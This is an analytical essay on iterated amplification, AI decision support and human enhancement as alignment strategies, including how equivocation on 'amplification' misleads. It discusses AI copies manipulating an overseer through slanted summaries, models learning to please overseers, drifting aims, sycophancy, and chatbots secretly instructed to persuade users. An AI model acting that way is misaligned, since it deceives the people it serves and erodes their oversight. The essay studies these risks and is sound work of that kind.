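A medicines regulator could keep many skilled officials and still license drugs that it would once have refused. Its model might have learned a slightly different standard of acceptable risk, the output of its tools might have persuaded officials to abandon their own standard, or the officials themselves might have changed. Each kind of amplification therefore needs an argument that people's original aims survive it.

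### An argument by induction

Christiano's argument for iterated amplification has the form of a mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. The first one falls, and each one that falls knocks over the next. The argument has four parts:

1. The first system is aligned. It might be H, the human expert, working alone or with a very weak model.
2. Amplification preserves alignment, so H and several copies of an aligned model form an aligned team.
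3. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the team that supplies the answers is smart enough compared with the model that learns from them.
4. Amplification makes the team smart enough.

If all four hold, every model in the series is aligned, however capable, and nobody has to align a powerful system from scratch. Christiano has argued that before anyone builds an AI with an IQ of 200, they can have an aligned one with an IQ of 199 to help them. He also expects either amplification or distillation to contain almost all of the difficulty.

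### Aligned for which tasks?

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that "preserving alignment" means anything definite. He argues that a system is usually aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. For example, a spam filter may serve people well only because it has no influence over what they send each other.

Let Mₙ be the model after n rounds, Tₙ the tasks people give it, and Pₙ the actions open to it. Armstrong accepts that some procedure could guarantee that if Mₙ is aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ, then Mₙ₊₁ is also aligned on Tₙ with Pₙ. But people want Mₙ₊₁ because it can do more, so the induction works only if it is aligned on Tₙ₊₁ with Pₙ₊₁, which is much harder to show.

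Christiano responds by strengthening the definition of alignment. A model counts as aligned only if it avoids unaligned actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves this property. The induction then works, but its first step is much harder to satisfy, because a model that behaves well may not judge its successor well. Similarly, a kind babysitter may not know how to choose a good headteacher, let alone one who would choose a good education minister.

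Splitting up the work creates another difficulty, because a copy that knows only its own small task can't always tell what would be harmful. Armstrong imagines an AI that is driving someone to an important meeting and has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon. The answer depends on whether the pigeon is a common one or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every copy the full context would supply that information, but it would defeat the purpose of splitting the task.

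H also has to rely on the copies for summaries, and a summary can mislead without containing anything false. In the regulator's case, one copy might report that the blood thinner saves 40 people in every 10,000 from a stroke. Another might report that 9,960 of the 10,000 get no such benefit and 15 have a serious bleed. Both reports are true, but they might lead the same official to different decisions. A bias that all the copies share is enough to control H in this way, even if they don't conspire.

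Armstrong also describes how such a bias could grow. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one of them offers a plan H likes. Distillation then teaches the next model to produce plans that quickly win H's approval. He thinks the model could be extremely good at manipulating H after about four more rounds. Looking for corrupted copies could make this worse, because it favours copies that look honest, and a corrupt copy may look more honest than an honest one. Even a well-meaning H who distrusts the people at a higher level might use the copies to push those people in the right direction, and training would then teach the next model to manipulate people.

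A commenter replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's scheme. A corrigible system tries to help its user and keep the user in control, so it doesn't need a complete and correct set of values. Corrigibility may be easier to learn than such values, and small errors may matter less. Slightly wrong values give a system a reason to resist correction, but a corrigible system that makes small mistakes can still let people switch it off. The commenter admitted that this advantage might be illusory.

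Corrigibility would remove the motive to manipulate H, but not the difficulty with summaries. A copy that wants to leave the decision to the official still has to put either the strokes or the bleeds first. Armstrong's worry about inconsistent preferences also remains, because an official whose view depends on the order doesn't yet have a settled view for the copy to respect.

### Good people in a large machine

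Yudkowsky makes another argument against the second step in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers by following written rules for handling Chinese characters. The person couldn't use the room to order the food they like, because they don't know what any of the messages mean. Yudkowsky argues that, in the same way, thousands of good people who each handle a tiny piece of a problem can't make the whole system good if none of them understands what it is doing.

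His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires a good grasp of calculus to understand. Suppose each person in the tree starts with arithmetic and has one day, enough to learn some algebra. Together they might follow steps that amount to using the technique, but none of them could tell whether the result was for a good or bad purpose.

Christiano replied that his argument doesn't assume that a whole made of good parts will be good. Misalignment, he wrote, "isn't a thing that magically happens" but results from particular optimisation pressures, such as rewarding a system for approval. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search together, and that amplification works only if they can improve without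 doing so. So the two mainly disagree about whether people can do difficult thinking in pieces they understand. Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. The toy experiments of 2018 can't settle it because they had no human participants.

Yudkowsky objects to distillation because he thinks it is easier to test for a wanted property than for the absence of unwanted ones. For example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

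Perfect imitation would avoid this problem, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. This part of Christiano's idea interested Yudkowsky most, but he thinks imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that imitated the great Go player Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar would be harder to build than one that beat him. Anyone able to train a perfect imitation of a human would already have a dangerously powerful AI.

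Whether an imperfect imitation of a person is safe depends largely on how it is imperfect. A copy that is slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical is probably safe, but one that merely passes for the person might differ from them in any way that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He relies instead on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer sees enough of a model's thinking to recognise harmful side effects, and on reliability, meaning ways to find the situations in which a model would behave badly or to show that there are none. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor doesn't show that informed oversight is impossible, but it suggests that it may be getting harder.

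Yudkowsky also doubts the fourth step. He wrote that he wasn't sure a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent the wheel. If the team stops improving at some level, it can't safely train a model beyond it. Christiano thinks even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

### How small risks add up

Even if every round usually works, an induction with many rounds has many chances to fail. If each round has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the original aims, the chance that they survive 20 rounds is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent per round, the chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

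| Chance of keeping the aims in each round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, so success in the first ten is no evidence about the eleventh. Real rounds might share a cause of failure. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the method has a flaw that ruins the first round, and it otherwise always works, the aims have a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 20 rounds. On the other hand, each round might be riskier than the last because the models are more capable and harder to check. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first round, 2 per cent in the second, and so on up to 20 per cent, the chance of surviving all 20 is only about 10 per cent.

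Developers could take smaller steps, so that each model is only slightly more capable than its overseer, but they would need more steps. If half-sized steps are each half as risky, 40 rounds at 99.5 per cent give the same 82 per cent chance as before. Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size. If half-sized steps each carry a quarter of the risk, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

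The table also assumes that nobody ever repairs a failure. If people catch and repair four out of five failures before the next round starts, a 5 per cent risk becomes 1 per cent, and the chance that the aims survive 20 rounds rises from 36 to 82 per cent. People might also repair failures in later rounds. Suppose each round has a 5 per cent chance of losing the aims and a 50 per cent chance of restoring aims that an earlier round lost. The chance that the model has the right aims then settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent, however many rounds follow.

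Repairing drift is the best response to the discouraging numbers, but it needs a corrector who still knows the original aims. If Mₙ has already drifted when it checks Mₙ₊₁, it may approve the same mistake. A capable model with the wrong aims might also hide them, so a 50 per cent chance of repair is optimistic.

Aims can also drift instead of disappearing all at once. Armstrong compares the method to a "random walk in the space of minds." If 20 rounds each shift the model's aims by one unit in an unrelated direction, the typical distance from the start is √20, or about 4.5 units. If the shifts all go in the same direction, such as towards whatever H finds pleasant to read, the distance is 20 units. A steady bias therefore does much more damage than random errors of the same size.

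### When advice changes the person

Decision support leaves people's values in their own heads, but advice can change those too. People should change their minds when they hear good reasons, so it is hard to say which changes are harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting the economy above the environment when they don't really hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express their views. Only the second changes the person's value judgement, but in all three cases they act against what they care about.

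Sharma and colleagues looked for these patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Another copy of Claude rated each conversation, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. Anthropic reports a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and of actions that don't fit the person's values in 1 in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

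These figures measure how often a conversation could have done harm, and the researchers rarely knew what happened afterwards. In some cases, though, people returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, and "it wasn't me" was one theme in their comments.

People rated the risky conversations more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when people appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings. This also matters for training, because developers often use human ratings to teach models what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

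### Flattery

The most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs was sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one test, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

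In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that didn't flatter. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a more reassuring result. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to give a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the person's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict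 the result, 82 per cent expected the AI to push people further apart.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with AI that didn't flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering AI with no AI. A flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still provide useful information. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, the convergence weakened but didn't reverse. People also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, so they may like roughly the amount of flattery that current models offer.

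On tasks with a correct answer, the AI made people somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The convergence on questions of value is harder to interpret. If an AI persuades generous people to give less and stingy people to give more, they end up closer together, but this doesn't show that either group is acting more faithfully on its own values. Both groups also became more confident in their choices, but flattery would have the same effect.

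### Persuasion and dependence

An AI might also promote a view of its own. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

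The secret campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. About 40% of people never had a conversation that mentioned it. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be only about 0.06 standard deviations.

This is reassuring about secret campaigns to change voters' minds, but less reassuring about decision tools, because someone who asks a tool about a decision has already raised the subject. In another experiment, closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long conversations full of information persuade people most, and a good briefing on a new drug would fit that description.

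Friends and colleagues can correct an adviser's bad advice only if people keep talking to them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who talked to an AI about an emotional experience became more willing to choose AI again, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations about personal matters reduced people's preference for talking to humans by 10.3 per cent and raised their preference for AI by 11.6 per cent, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week trial with 1,364 people, found that a sycophantic AI narrowed the gap between seeking advice from AI and seeking it from close friends and family.

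### What reduces the effect

Lawmakers have considered warning labels, but these seem to do little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a flattering AI. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the AI, but it didn't significantly reduce their conviction that they were right or increase their willingness to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

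Changing how the model answers looks more promising. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that turning a user's statement into a question before the model answers reduces sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, "My sister is being unreasonable about the wedding" would become "Is my sister being unreasonable about the wedding?" MLex's *Phrasing of prompts can shift chatbots' agreement levels, UK testing finds* (2026) reports a 24 per cent reduction in agreement across models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

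Anthropic considers reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient," because people often ask the AI to decide for them and then accept the answer with little resistance. It suggests building safeguards that look for patterns across many conversations and teaching people to recognise when they are giving up their own judgement. An AI could also ask what the person cares about before it answers, though someone who wants a script may find that annoying.

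### The motives of enhanced people

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancement largely avoids these difficulties because humans come "pre-aligned," as they put it on the If Anyone Builds It website. The smartest people alive have much the same social feelings as everyone else, and a somewhat smarter person would still have a human brain and human emotions, so nobody would have to instill human motives in them.

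Some critics find this inconsistent. They argue that anyone who fears a machine much smarter than people should also fear a person with an IQ of 300 and ordinary drives for status. Ordinary people have started wars and robbed their own countries, and they might have done more damage with more ability.

Defenders of enhancement distinguish good behaviour from good intentions. A language model may give kind answers without caring about anyone, in which case nobody knows what it would do if it were more capable. Most people care about others to some extent, and there is no obvious reason why a modest increase in intelligence would stop them. The critics' figure is also much higher than most proposals. Even Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations above average is an IQ of about 205.

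The counter-reply is therefore strongest for small, slow changes, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want. But an enhanced person's position in society would change along with their brain. Someone who has always been kind to colleagues may behave differently when governments depend on them.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, by an advocate of enhancement through brain implants, takes the risk of changed motives more seriously. It mentions a patient who used an electrode in her brain to give herself pleasure so often that she neglected her obligations. The author worries more about changes that leave ability intact, such as less empathy for outsiders, than about changes like hers, which make a person less capable. People can examine their own motives, and the author hopes that greater intelligence would help them do so. It might, but intelligent people are also good at justifying what they want.

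A commenter on that essay would choose people who have made sacrifices to keep promises when they expected no reward. General kindness might not be enough, because someone who wants as much happiness as possible could decide to replace existing people with happier ones. A specific commitment to the people already alive would rule this out, if the person kept it.

### The worry about a power grab

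Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably worry about enhanced researchers seizing power. They think the risk is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with the right incentives. They don't describe that institution in detail. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* similarly suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing several people together so that no one has the power alone. It admits that this still means trusting someone to be good.

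These conditions fit adults, whose character can be assessed before enhancement. The more feasible methods work on embryos, which have no past behavior from which to judge their altruism. An institution could wait until the children grew up and choose the most trustworthy, but it couldn't withdraw the enhancement from the others.

If each of 20 researchers in a group independently has a 1 per cent chance of trying to seize power, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will try. The arithmetic is the same for 20 rounds of training, but in a group the other 19 people are a safeguard, because they are still there and are clever enough to see what is happening. This safeguard fails if they all share an interest, such as keeping the institution's power.

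### Noticing and undoing the damage

| | What goes wrong | Who is likely to notice | How far people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The model's aims drift from H's | Someone outside the loop who has a record of H's original judgements | They can go back to an earlier model, if they kept one and still control the system |
| Decision support | Flattery or a hidden slant changes what people choose | Friends, colleagues or researchers, often before the user | They can change the tool, but not a decision that has already done harm |
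| Enhancement | Very capable people seek power or stop caring about others | Their equals first, and others if the behaviour is open | They can dismiss the person or switch off an implant, but can't remove genes from an adult |

Drift in a model is technically the easiest of these to reverse, since developers can store every version. But it can also spread the furthest before anyone notices, because thousands of offices might use the same model. Enhanced people can't copy themselves and would take decades to become numerous, which would give everyone else more time to respond.

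Two of the failures can also combine. Suppose a flattering tool gradually persuades the officials at a medicines regulator to accept more bleeds for each stroke prevented, and the regulator then trains a model on their answers. Comparing the model with the officials would reveal nothing wrong, because the model would have accurately learned their new standard. The regulator could guard against this by having its officials judge a few hundred cases before it introduced the tool, then keeping their answers for comparison. If their later judgements differed, the regulator would still have to find out whether the officials had learned something or had given in to the tool's persuasion.

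## Arguments that change the meaning of the word midway

A medicines regulator might answer worries about drifting standards by saying that it uses AI only to amplify people. This is a good answer if "amplify" means giving officials tools whose advice they can reject, but a poor one if it means having a model learn from officials and then issue licences by itself.

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and works only if the difference goes unnoticed. For example:

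1. Maria is a doctor.
2. Doctors can prescribe antibiotics.
3. So Maria can prescribe antibiotics.

Suppose Maria has a doctorate in history, and someone argues that she can prescribe antibiotics because she is a doctor and doctors can prescribe antibiotics. Replacing "doctor" with a more specific description, and keeping it the same throughout, reveals the fault. If the description is "person with a doctorate in history", it fits Maria, but such a doctorate doesn't qualify anyone to prescribe antibiotics. If it is "physician", the claim about prescribing is true, but the argument doesn't show that Maria is a physician. The conclusion could still be true, because she may also have gone to medical school, but this argument gives no reason to believe it.

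People can equivocate without meaning to deceive anyone, most easily when a word's senses are close. The three meanings of "amplification" are at least as close as the two meanings of "doctor."

### "A human in the loop"

Recursive reward modelling is a training method in which AI helps people to evaluate the AI they are training. In an online discussion, one of the researchers who developed it tried to explain how it related to Christiano's work, and described amplification as "a broad framework for training ML systems with a human in the loop" (ML is machine learning). Nobody in that discussion went on to make the following argument, which is constructed, but a company could easily put it in a brochure:

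1. We trained our model by amplifying human experts. (Iterated amplification)
2. Amplification keeps a human in the loop. (Iterated amplification, if people took part in the training)
3. When a human is in the loop, someone can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. (Decision support)
4. So someone can stop our model's bad decisions.

Suppose an insurer trained a model on answers that three claims assessors gave with the model's help. The model later rejects a claim overnight, when two of the assessors are asleep and the third has retired. No human is in the loop for that decision, even though the assessors were in the loop during training.

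Christiano's answer to the researcher casts doubt on the claim about training too. He wrote that "the human isn't really an essential part" and thought developers might well begin with a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead of a person. Neither amplification nor distillation, as he defined them, has to include a human. The researcher had listed AlphaGo as an example of amplification, although it improved by playing against itself. Christiano added that the finished systems would presumably interact a lot with people, but that is a prediction about how people will use them.

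If "amplification" means iterated amplification throughout, the insurer can say that its assessors' judgement shaped the model, which gives some reason to expect the model to weigh claims as they did. The insurer could keep a human in the loop by having an assessor review every refusal, but the control would then come from that review, however the insurer had trained the model.

### "Back off and augment"

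In another online discussion, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment." He thinks that experiments on AI too weak to be dangerous won't show how to make dangerous AI safe, and he doesn't expect a clever theory to succeed either. When a researcher asked how augmented people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky replied that they could solve it however they liked, and that any group still needing his hints "should wait and augment harder."

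One commenter called this "basically OpenAI's alignment plan, but worse," with humans in the place of AI. Written out, the commenter's argument is roughly this:

1. OpenAI plans to leave much of alignment to researchers who are abler than today's. (These researchers are AI models)
2. Yudkowsky plans to leave alignment to researchers who are abler than today's. (Cognitive enhancement)
3. Abler AI models are easier to control than abler people, because society accepts restrictions on AI that it would never accept on humans, and developers have stronger reasons to impose them.
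4. So Yudkowsky's plan is OpenAI's plan with a worse choice of researcher.

Another commenter replied that the two plans were quite different. Making humans more intelligent, on the presumption that they are aligned, is "a biology problem," while making AI aligned, on the presumption that it is intelligent, is "a computer science problem."

The comparison is sound up to a point, since both plans leave a successor to work out how to align a superintelligence. Anyone who criticises OpenAI for this should explain why it is acceptable when the successor is human. A third participant asked why augmented people would give any weight to the wishes of people alive now, and the same question applies to an AI.

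The doubtful step is treating the two successors as interchangeable. Ease of control matters most when you don't trust a researcher's motives. If enhanced people kept ordinary human motives, they would need less control than an AI whose motives were unknown, so an AI wouldn't necessarily be the better choice just because it was easier to restrict. The commenter's reply was that if people can become much more intelligent without becoming misaligned, AI probably can too. That may be right, but it is a further claim about how minds change as they become more capable, and comparing the plans doesn't establish it.

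The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two plans in an essay on automating alignment research. He uses "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) to mean AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks building an alignment MVP plausibly requires some success in giving AI human-like values, while enhanced people might have such values by default.

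Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. His example is a textbook on string theory. A reader who can't follow the equations can still find out who wrote the book and whether the author had any reason to mislead. Colleagues often have good evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to do good work, and Carlsmith expects such evidence to be harder to get for an AI.

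His distinction shows where the commenter was right. Suppose somebody produces a 3,000-page argument that a superintelligence will be safe, and no ordinary person can follow it. For anyone checking the argument itself, it makes no difference whether the author is an enhanced human or a machine. But people would know more about the motives of an enhanced human whose colleagues had worked with her for twenty years than about those of a newly released model. This advantage shrinks the more her enhancement changed her.

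Time could still make OpenAI's plan the better one. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but worries that it would require holding back AI for too long. He also argues that an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because if unaided humans could build an aligned superintelligence, they could build the MVP first and then have its help.

He warns against confusing an alignment MVP with a "hand-off," in which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. People might keep checking an automated researcher's work for years. But if the enhanced group needs no hints from anyone, ordinary people would have handed the problem off even though every researcher was human.

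### Merging with AI

Elon Musk has argued for about ten years that joining brains to AI would keep humans in control. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), he told Sam Altman that email, phones and computers already give everyone a digital extension of themselves and make them "effectively superhuman." But he thought the link between the brain and the extension was too slow. A fast brain interface would fix this "bandwidth issue" and turn the person into an "AI human symbiote." If anyone who wanted an interface could have one, he said, "then we solve the control problem as well," because "we are the AI, collectively."

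| Step in the argument | Meaning it uses |
|---|---|
| People already have a digital extension in their phones and computers | Decision support |
| A brain interface would make the link to that extension much faster | Decision support with less delay |
| With a fast enough link, the person and the AI become one | Cognitive enhancement |
| People who are the AI can't lose control to it | Cognitive enhancement |

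The meaning of "amplification" changes when an argument moves from a fast link between person and machine to a merger of the two. A faster link doesn't make the person think any better. FXStreet (2023) reports that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects brain interfaces to cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 decisions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to think about each one and 5 seconds to read it and reply. They can consider about 103 an hour. If an implant removes the 5 seconds, they can consider 120, which raises the share of decisions that a human has thought about from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent.

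Musk compared the merger to the relationship between the limbic system, which he called the primitive brain, and the cortex, which does the thinking. He said the two work well together and that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. But in this comparison the human is in the position of the limbic system, which produces wants such as hunger but can't check the cortex's reasoning. A merger might likewise let people supply the wants while the AI did the thinking, so people still couldn't check its reasons. Also, the limbic system and the cortex evolved together and die together, while an AI on a company's servers would keep running after its user died.

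The word "collectively" hides another gap in the argument. Musk feared that a dictator might get hold of a uniquely powerful AI, and his remedy was that everyone should have one. If this works, it works because access is equal, and it would work just as well if people used their AIs through keyboards. Equal access may not last, though. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin pointed out that AIs growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same ratio of power, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets bigger. Suppose one group's AI has a capability of 100 and another's has 80, and each grows every year by a percentage equal to its current capability. After three years they have about 4,200 and 1,590, so the lead has grown from 25 per cent to about 165 per cent.

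Altman uses "merge" even more broadly than most people use "amplification." According to *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), he has said that merging might start with becoming "really close friends with a chatbot," and that the extreme version is uploading one's brain to the cloud. In 2017 he thought humanity could either find a successful way to merge or "fade into an evolutionary tree branch." A friendship with a chatbot doesn't change the person's abilities, so it can't be evidence that merging lets people keep up with AI.

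His more recent wishes are modest. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and quotes him as saying, "Maybe I want read-only." A read-only device picks up signals from the brain and sends none back, so it would let him prompt ChatGPT without typing.

Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises a natural way to "seamlessly interact with AI" and says that such interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Relying on AI to interpret intent could leave people with less control than a keyboard does. Suppose someone briefly thinks of cancelling a dinner, and the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that they mean it. If it sends the message without asking, the AI has taken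 over part of the decision. A designer could require confirmation, but that would make the interface slower.

Buterin's argument is more careful. He expects superintelligence to run the world because it will be so much more powerful than ordinary intelligence. He thinks anyone who wants people to keep their agency should favor human superintelligence over artificial superintelligence. His route begins with tools that people use with a keyboard and mouse, goes on to eye tracking and brain interfaces, and ends with people uploading their minds to computers. He has also mentioned improving the brain biologically. He says he could be totally wrong about the route and that people should probably explore about ten at once.

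He therefore distinguishes a tool from a better mind, and expects the first to lead to the second. But only the late stages would make people more capable, while the early ones make them better connected. Someone who stopped at the brain interface would have a very convenient tool, but the superintelligence would still be artificial.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, called the idea a false hope. He asked whether a pure machine or a machine built around a bird would fly faster from New York to London. The bird would only slow the machine down, and he expects a human brain to do the same to an AI. Companies and countries that feel pressure to adopt AI would feel the same pressure to leave the human out.

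Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while intelligence depends heavily on social skills that humans evolved over a long time. He added that developers are already building the plane around a bird, because they train AI on enormous amounts of text and video made by people. This reply changes the meaning again, because Wiblin was asking whether a living person would contribute to an AI's work after training, not whether human writing contributes to the training. Engineers can learn a great deal from birds and still build a plane with no bird on board. Buterin granted that competition might eventually push people out even if human abilities are useful for now.

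Musk has kept to his argument, at least in court. When he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he described the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that symbiosis could achieve "an AI that is better for humanity" (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*). Yet in an interview published three months later, he said he expected that humans would no longer be in control in ten years (The Economist, 2026, *Elon Musk on AI*). These statements are compatible if he thinks the implants will come too late or won't be enough. Teslarati quotes an earlier version of his claim, that a brain interface "maybe solves the control problem."

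If "merging" means a faster link throughout, the remaining claim is that people should be able to steer AI easily and often. Buterin has made this claim on its own. In August 2025 he complained that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible, and said that more opportunities for human input are "better for safety" (MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*). In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026), he argued that AI should be a bicycle for the mind. This is a good case for decision support, which doesn't require an implant.

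### "Tools to augment and elevate people"

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them." Torres, a philosopher and a severe critic of the AI industry, sets this beside OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, the thing the company exists to build: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Altman's post is reassuring about such systems only if readers complete it in something like this way:

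1. OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people. (Decision support)
2. People whose tools augment them still do the work and make the decisions. (Decision support)
3. So the systems OpenAI is building won't replace people. (Systems that work alone)

Altman didn't write the last two sentences. Torres thinks Altman meant to calm people worried about layoffs. That is plausible, but it is a guess about his motives. Altman may just have been describing the products he most wants to sell.

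An AI system can augment and replace people at the same time. Suppose a builder who pays a bookkeeper for one day a week gives the accounts to an AI agent instead. The agent replaces the bookkeeper and augments the builder, who can now run the business without a bookkeeper. If the agent also chases late payments and decides which customers get more time to pay, it replaces the builder in some decisions too. A company that promises to augment people should therefore say which people it means and what they will still do.

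If "augment" still means decision support, OpenAI's post states an aim for products that people steer. It offers no reassurance about a system that works alone for a week. To offer that, OpenAI would have to say who checks the week's work and how long they have to do it. Deep Cogito creates a similar problem by using "amplification" for a training loop without people, because the word sounds safe to anyone who remembers Christiano's version.

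### Borrowed evidence

People can also change the meaning between a claim and the evidence for it. Buterin does this in the 80,000 Hours interview. While making pictures with an image generator, he found that a single prompt is enough to dazzle people, but getting the picture you have in mind may take twenty rounds of asking, erasing and redrawing. He concluded that skilled people working with AI would remain valuable, then described a "natural pipeline" from such tools to brain interfaces and finally to merging.

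His experience is decent evidence about image tools. Only the user knows which picture they want, so their corrections improve the picture. But his experience is not evidence about whether an implant would make anyone a better artist, or whether an uploaded mind would still be in charge of anything.

Another of his examples starts with tools and ends with trained imitation. Bitcoinist reports his view that AI done wrong creates independent, self-replicating life, while AI done right is "mecha suits for the human mind." A mecha suit is a giant robot piloted from inside by a person. According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, he pointed to video tools that let people adjust the result as they go, and also suggested that whole groups could get a mecha suit by distilling human judgement through a prediction market. Traders bet on what a slow and expensive process would decide, and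 make or lose money depending on whether they are right, so the market comes to imitate the process at a much lower cost.

For example, a city might receive 1,000 grant applications when its expert panel has time to judge only 50. Traders bet on how the panel would judge each application. The panel then judges 50 chosen at random, and only the bets on those 50 pay out. The city follows the market's predictions for the other 950.

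This may be a good system, but nobody steers it when it decides those 950 cases. The market has the role that X, the model in training, has in iterated amplification, and the panel has the role of H. The success of video tools that people steer is therefore no evidence for this system. The city can easily collect the right evidence by comparing the market with the panel on the 50 cases that both have judged. If they disagree on 5, the best estimate is that the panel would disagree with about 95 of the market's other decisions. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 200.

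Someone could easily misuse the 2018 training experiments in the same way, by arguing that "iterated amplification learned all five of its test tasks, so AI assistants will help officials with hard decisions." No officials took part in those experiments. Someone could also make the opposite mistake with the Swedish breast-screening trial. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can detect more cancers with AI, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the radiologists' answers would share their priorities.

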